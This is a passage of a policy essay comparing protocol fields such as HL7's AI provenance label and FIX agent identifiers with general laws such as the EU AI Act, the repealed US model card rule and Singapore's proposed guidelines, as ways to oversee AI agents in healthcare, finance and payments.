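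Conformance tests, by contrast, check whether software can fill in the field correctly. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) points out that payment standards reduce broad questions of trust to testable technical requirements, while AI developers still disagree over who should evaluate their models. Testing a label is a much narrower task than evaluating a model. A tester can feed the software 20 results from an AI system and 20 from laboratory staff, then count how many it labels correctly.

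Passing such a test does not show that a firm uses the feature every day. A clinic may switch it off, or connect a new AI tool that bypasses it. Regulators that rely on tests, as US regulators do when they certify health record software, also need to check software in use. One practical method is to send a few known test records through the whole chain each month, from the clinic's AI system to the hospital, and see whether the labels arrive.

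Required tests can also delay adoption, as the wait for certified chip terminals showed. For a simple label, it would make sense to let suppliers run a public test themselves and publish the results, and to require outside certification only for fields that determine who pays for a loss.

Evidence is strongest when a system produces it as part of its work, as a payment chip does. An AI provider could sign each output together with the model's name and version, so that a clinic could not credit the output to a different model without invalidating the signature. But the clinic could still copy the text into a new record without the signature.

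## Choosing between a protocol field and a general law

Asset managers, card networks and the EU all got firms to fill in new fields by penalizing those that left them empty. Their success suggests that fields in sector protocols may shape the oversight of AI agents more than broad AI laws will. This is largely right for recording what an agent did, but the case is much weaker for limiting what an agent may do or protecting people who never see the messages that carry these fields.

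In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that society needs shared systems and protocols outside the agents as well as safer agents. They compare these to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages, without which online shopping would be hard to trust. The infrastructure would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or firm, shape how agents deal with others, and help detect and undo harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, so that an investigator could tell one customer's agent from another's even if both use the same model.

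### The case for fields, and what weakens it

A firm that wants to trade, send health records or take cards has to use its industry's protocol, so a standard can reach most of an industry. In the US, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified health software, although certification is voluntary, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But much of this adoption is due to government, because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. A firm that uses a protocol can also still leave an optional field empty.

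Fields are also more exact than laws. The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits and override its output. Two hospitals could meet that duty in very different ways, and an inspector would have to visit both to compare them. HL7's draft provenance record has a place for the reviewer's name, so software could count in minutes how many results have no reviewer listed.

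A protocol field's weakness is that the sender fills it in, and an exact entry can make a false statement seem more credible than it should. Cryptography solves part of this problem. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records what the user has delegated to it. The tokens build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with" buttons, so many services already have some of the software. A service that receives the tokens can check that the user gave the agent this permission, but it still has to trust the sender about anything that happened elsewhere.

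The field's clearest advantage is speed. Suppose a faulty agent sends 500 orders an hour without a required identifier. An exchange that checks the field can reject the first one, while a regulator reviewing the day's trading the next morning would find more than 3,000. But the exchange's check catches only missing or invalid entries. If an agent with a valid identifier orders the wrong shares, the order still passes the check.

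A record prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on US health policy, describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 of every 100 requests, and human clinical reviewers approved 22 of the other 38, bringing the approval rate to 84%. Some of those 22 may be doubtful cases that the vendors meant people to decide, so the figures do not give the AI's error rate.

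A label saying "AI involved" would have been the same on all 100 requests. The 22 patients got their treatment approved because reviewers had the authority to overrule the software. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. It could do this because it was both their customer and their regulator. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

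Protocols also cross borders more easily than laws. A broker can send FIX orders to Paris and Chicago, and the same payment card works in both cities. Peter Cihon argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that international standards could spread good practice among AI developers in countries whose governments had not agreed on rules.

A drawback of using a protocol field is that private bodies make choices for people who have no vote in them. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that technical expertise alone did not decide outcomes in international bodies for product and accounting standards. Firms had more influence if they learned of proposals early and if their national standards system helped them present a single position. EMVCo's process fits this pattern, since its Associates saw the agentic draft before shops and consumer groups did. Companies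 also lobby legislatures, but voters can replace the legislators.

### The US rule on model cards and its repeal

The US is about to drop a legal transparency requirement for AI in health software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health software, adopted the requirement in a 2024 rule called HTI-1. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give its users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks and training data, and how the developer tested it. ONC also calls the set of attributes a model card.

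According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date.

ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026 that removes both the model card and the risk management requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December, apart from a few amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The model card requirement is therefore still in force in early December.

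The agency first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It finally removed 14, revised seven and kept 39 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removed the model card, although a large majority of those who commented on this opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic.

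#### ONC's reasons

ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice (2026) sets out in a letter opposing it:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or changed a source attribute.
- The savings and benefits that ONC had predicted in HTI-1 had not appeared.
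- Technology companies outside the certification programme sell similar AI tools without having to publish model cards.
- Removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

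The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement does not mention model cards.

#### California's objections

In 2022 the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in the decision tools they bought. Many answered that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and that the vendor kept important details of the model secret. Drawing on these answers, Bonta argued that the hospitals needed the model card, and that ONC should improve it if some users found it hard to follow.

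Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. This only partly answers ONC, because it shows that people want the information but not that they use it. The respondents were also members of an organisation that promotes model cards.

ONC's evidence has a similar gap. The requirement had been in force for about a year when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time for published research. Hospital committees also have little reason to publish records of their use of model cards. Some commenters pointed out that the card was mainly for the teams who buy tools and check their safety, not for doctors on shift.

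ONC therefore had a reasonable case for no longer requiring developers to build screens for clinicians, but a weaker case for no longer requiring them to supply the information at all. A narrower rule could have required developers to send hospitals a file with this information when they buy a tool and after each major update.

The discrimination rule still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, but from 28 December certification will no longer require developers of health record software to give them that information. The FDA does not fill this gap, because many of the decision tools built into the software fall outside its device reviews. A large hospital group can write the 31 attributes into its contracts, but a two-doctor clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

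#### Security tags and access by AI systems

HL7 classes its AI code as a security label, which could easily be confused with a separate US criterion called "security tags". ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists that criterion among those the agency proposed to remove or revise. The criterion covers marks on summaries of a patient's care that restrict who may see or pass on sensitive information. It uses the older CDA document format, which HL7's AI guide does not cover, so ONC's decision on security tags neither requires developers to use the AI label nor prevents them from using it.

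ONC also proposed extending its rules against information blocking, which stop companies from unreasonably withholding health data, to cover access by autonomous AI systems, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It has put off its decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). If ONC returns to the idea, it should decide at the same time how such a system has to identify itself. Otherwise a clinic might have to open its records to an agent without learning who runs it.

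### Can HL7's label replace the model card?

A model card describes a tool, while the label marks one piece of data.

| | Model card under HTI-1 | HL7's draft label |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A predictive tool | One record |
| Main reader | The team that buys or oversees the tool | The person or software that receives the record |
| When it is useful | Before purchase and after an update | Whenever someone uses the record |
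| Content | 31 attributes | One code for AI involvement |
| Status in December 2026 | Required until 28 December | Drafted |

One of Bonta's examples shows the difference. Hospitals and insurers across the US used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

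HL7's label would not have exposed the fault in that algorithm, because a doctor would have seen the same code on every patient's score. The fault was in what the algorithm predicted, and a model card with the entry "predicts future cost" could have alerted a careful buyer to it before any patient had a score. But a doctor could not have used the card to identify which of the 40 entries in a patient's record came from the algorithm.

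Some problems appear in neither individual records nor model cards. The University of California, San Francisco, reported bias in a tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could book a second patient for the same time. The tool led to more double bookings for poor and marginalised patients. Suppose staff using it double-book 180 of 1,000 patients in one group and 90 of 1,000 in another. Each appointment looks ordinary, and the model card may give a good overall accuracy. The hospital can find the problem only by comparing the groups. Labels and provenance records would help with that comparison by showing which bookings the tool influenced.

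A model card linked from a provenance record would not replace the HTI-1 rule. HL7 does not require the link or set minimum content for the card, and the card would arrive with the data, often after the hospital has bought the tool. If a sepsis score appears on a screen but is never saved, there may be no FHIR resource to label.

The label may become more useful as ONC changes its programme. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, ONC plans to build future requirements around FHIR connections that let software do more than read data, and it expects new products to combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol. Once outside agents can write to a patient's record through a certified connection, ONC would have good reason to require HL7's label on what they write.

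The repeal partly supports the claim about protocols, because a legal requirement that took effect in January 2025 will have lasted less than two years, while HL7 can keep working on its label under any administration. But HTI-1 put model cards into software that almost every US hospital uses, which HL7 cannot do alone.

### The EU AI Act covers fewer agents than it seems

The EU AI Act of 2024, the best-known general law on AI, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. The developer must design such a system to log events automatically while it runs. Developers and organisations that use the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Organisations that use the system must also assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and these people must be able to override or stop it.

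These duties would help with several of the problems in HL7's guide. Under the guide, a clinic can name a "verifier" who had no time to check anything, whereas the Act requires an overseer who is able to intervene. A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, also gives a company more reason to comply than an optional field does.

However, the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out many agents. In finance, it includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include a pension fund's trading agent or an agent that buys groceries. AI in medical devices is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as much diagnostic software does. The clinic's laboratory reader only copies values out of a PDF, so it may well not count as a medical device.

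The Act's transparency duties apply more widely, but they mainly protect people who deal with an AI system directly or see what it produces. A developer must make sure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. A hotel receptionist who receives an email from an agent should therefore find out that it came from AI. This duty does not require the agent to tell the hotel's software the same thing when it fills in a booking form, because it is not interacting with a person. For two of the three sectors, then, a field would record facts about agents that the EU's general AI law does not require anyone to disclose.

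The law also depends on standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching part of the Act. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public comment, in October 2025, and the bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

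The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties and for most high-risk uses. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to start the high-risk duties only once the standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Firms should check the latest timetable before planning around these dates.

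In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards bodies, where consumer and civil rights groups have little influence. A company can comply with the Act in other ways, but following the standard will usually be cheaper and safer. So a general law still relies on private rule-makers, although it lets a court or parliament overrule them.

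### Singapore's guidelines and FIX's reply

Singapore's approach lies between a general law and a protocol field. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions it supervises. They cover AI agents as well as older kinds of model. A firm's board and senior management would be responsible for AI risk. The firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, judge how much harm each could do, and match its controls to that risk. These guidelines would not be law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when supervising it.

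The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The FIX Trading Community responded with ten recommendations for regulating AI in trading, and others in the industry complained that the proposals were "overly broad" and too prescriptive. The complaint about breadth has some merit, because a trading firm needs to know which controls apply to a tool that summarises research for an analyst and which apply to an agent that sends orders to an exchange. But MAS had proposed to scale the controls to the risk, which partly addresses the complaint.

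FIX knows more than most regulators about how orders move between firms, but its members would have to pay for whatever MAS requires. MAS should therefore rely on FIX to design a field, but not to decide whether firms must fill it in.

The two approaches would work better together. Suppose a broker's inventory lists 12 agents, and each agent puts its inventory number in its orders. If one week's orders contain 13 different numbers, an agent is missing from the inventory. If one number accounts for 70% of the orders, and the broker rated that agent as low-risk, MAS has a reason to ask why. The field can reveal agents the firm forgot to list in its inventory, but it doesn't show how the firm controls them. Both the guidelines and FIX's agent fields are still proposals.

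### Dividing the work

A protocol field suits a duty to report information that the sender has when it sends the message and the recipient can use immediately, such as an agent's version or the amount left in a customer's budget. Duties that nobody in the transaction wants need a law. For example, a vendor and a hospital may both prefer not to discover that a tool treats poor patients worse, and the patients neither send nor receive the messages.

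Many duties need both, usually because an honest entry could cost the sender business.

| Duty | Best tool | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent, its version and the responsible firm | Field | The recipient can check it before acting |
| State what the customer authorised and how much is left | Field | The bank needs it before it approves the payment |
| Keep detailed logs and hand them to investigators | Law | The firm at fault often controls the logs |
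| Give a person the time and authority to overrule an agent | Law | A name in a field cannot create either |
| Check whether a tool treats groups of patients unfairly | Law | The harm appears only across many records |
| Disclose that AI took part | Both | The sender may lose business by admitting it |
| Record human review | Both | The field names the reviewer, and the law defines a real review |
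| Tell buyers how a tool works | Both | A shared format makes cards comparable, but vendors need a reason to supply them |
| Find and stop a faulty agent | Both | Version numbers show where it acted, and someone needs the power to shut it down |

The table leaves out who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Card networks can settle much of this in their own rules, as they did when they shifted liability for counterfeit fraud, and they are likely to act faster than a legislature. But consumers do not negotiate those rules, so the law should set a minimum, such as a right to a refund from an operator whose agent ignored a signed limit.

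A general law and a protocol field could work together to oversee human review. A health regulator could require that a person compare AI-extracted laboratory values with their source before a doctor relies on them. HL7 could add codes for "compared with source" and "approved without comparison", which its draft lacks. An auditor could then count the approvals made without comparison instead of reconstructing each review from logs and interviews, and the regulator could ask a clinic with thousands of such approvals to explain them. The legal duty would still be needed because, without it, a clinic has no reason to record that it skipped the comparison.

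If a law names one version of a standard, firms may have to keep using it after the standards body has fixed its faults. ONC handles this by letting developers certify to newer versions of some standards. The EU has the opposite problem, because late standards delay its law. A law could avoid that delay by requiring a minimum set of information from a fixed date, in any readable format: the name of the system, its version, the responsible firm and whoever reviewed the output. Firms could move to the standard's fields when these are ready. Until then, a hospital would at least know whom to call about a wrong potassium value.
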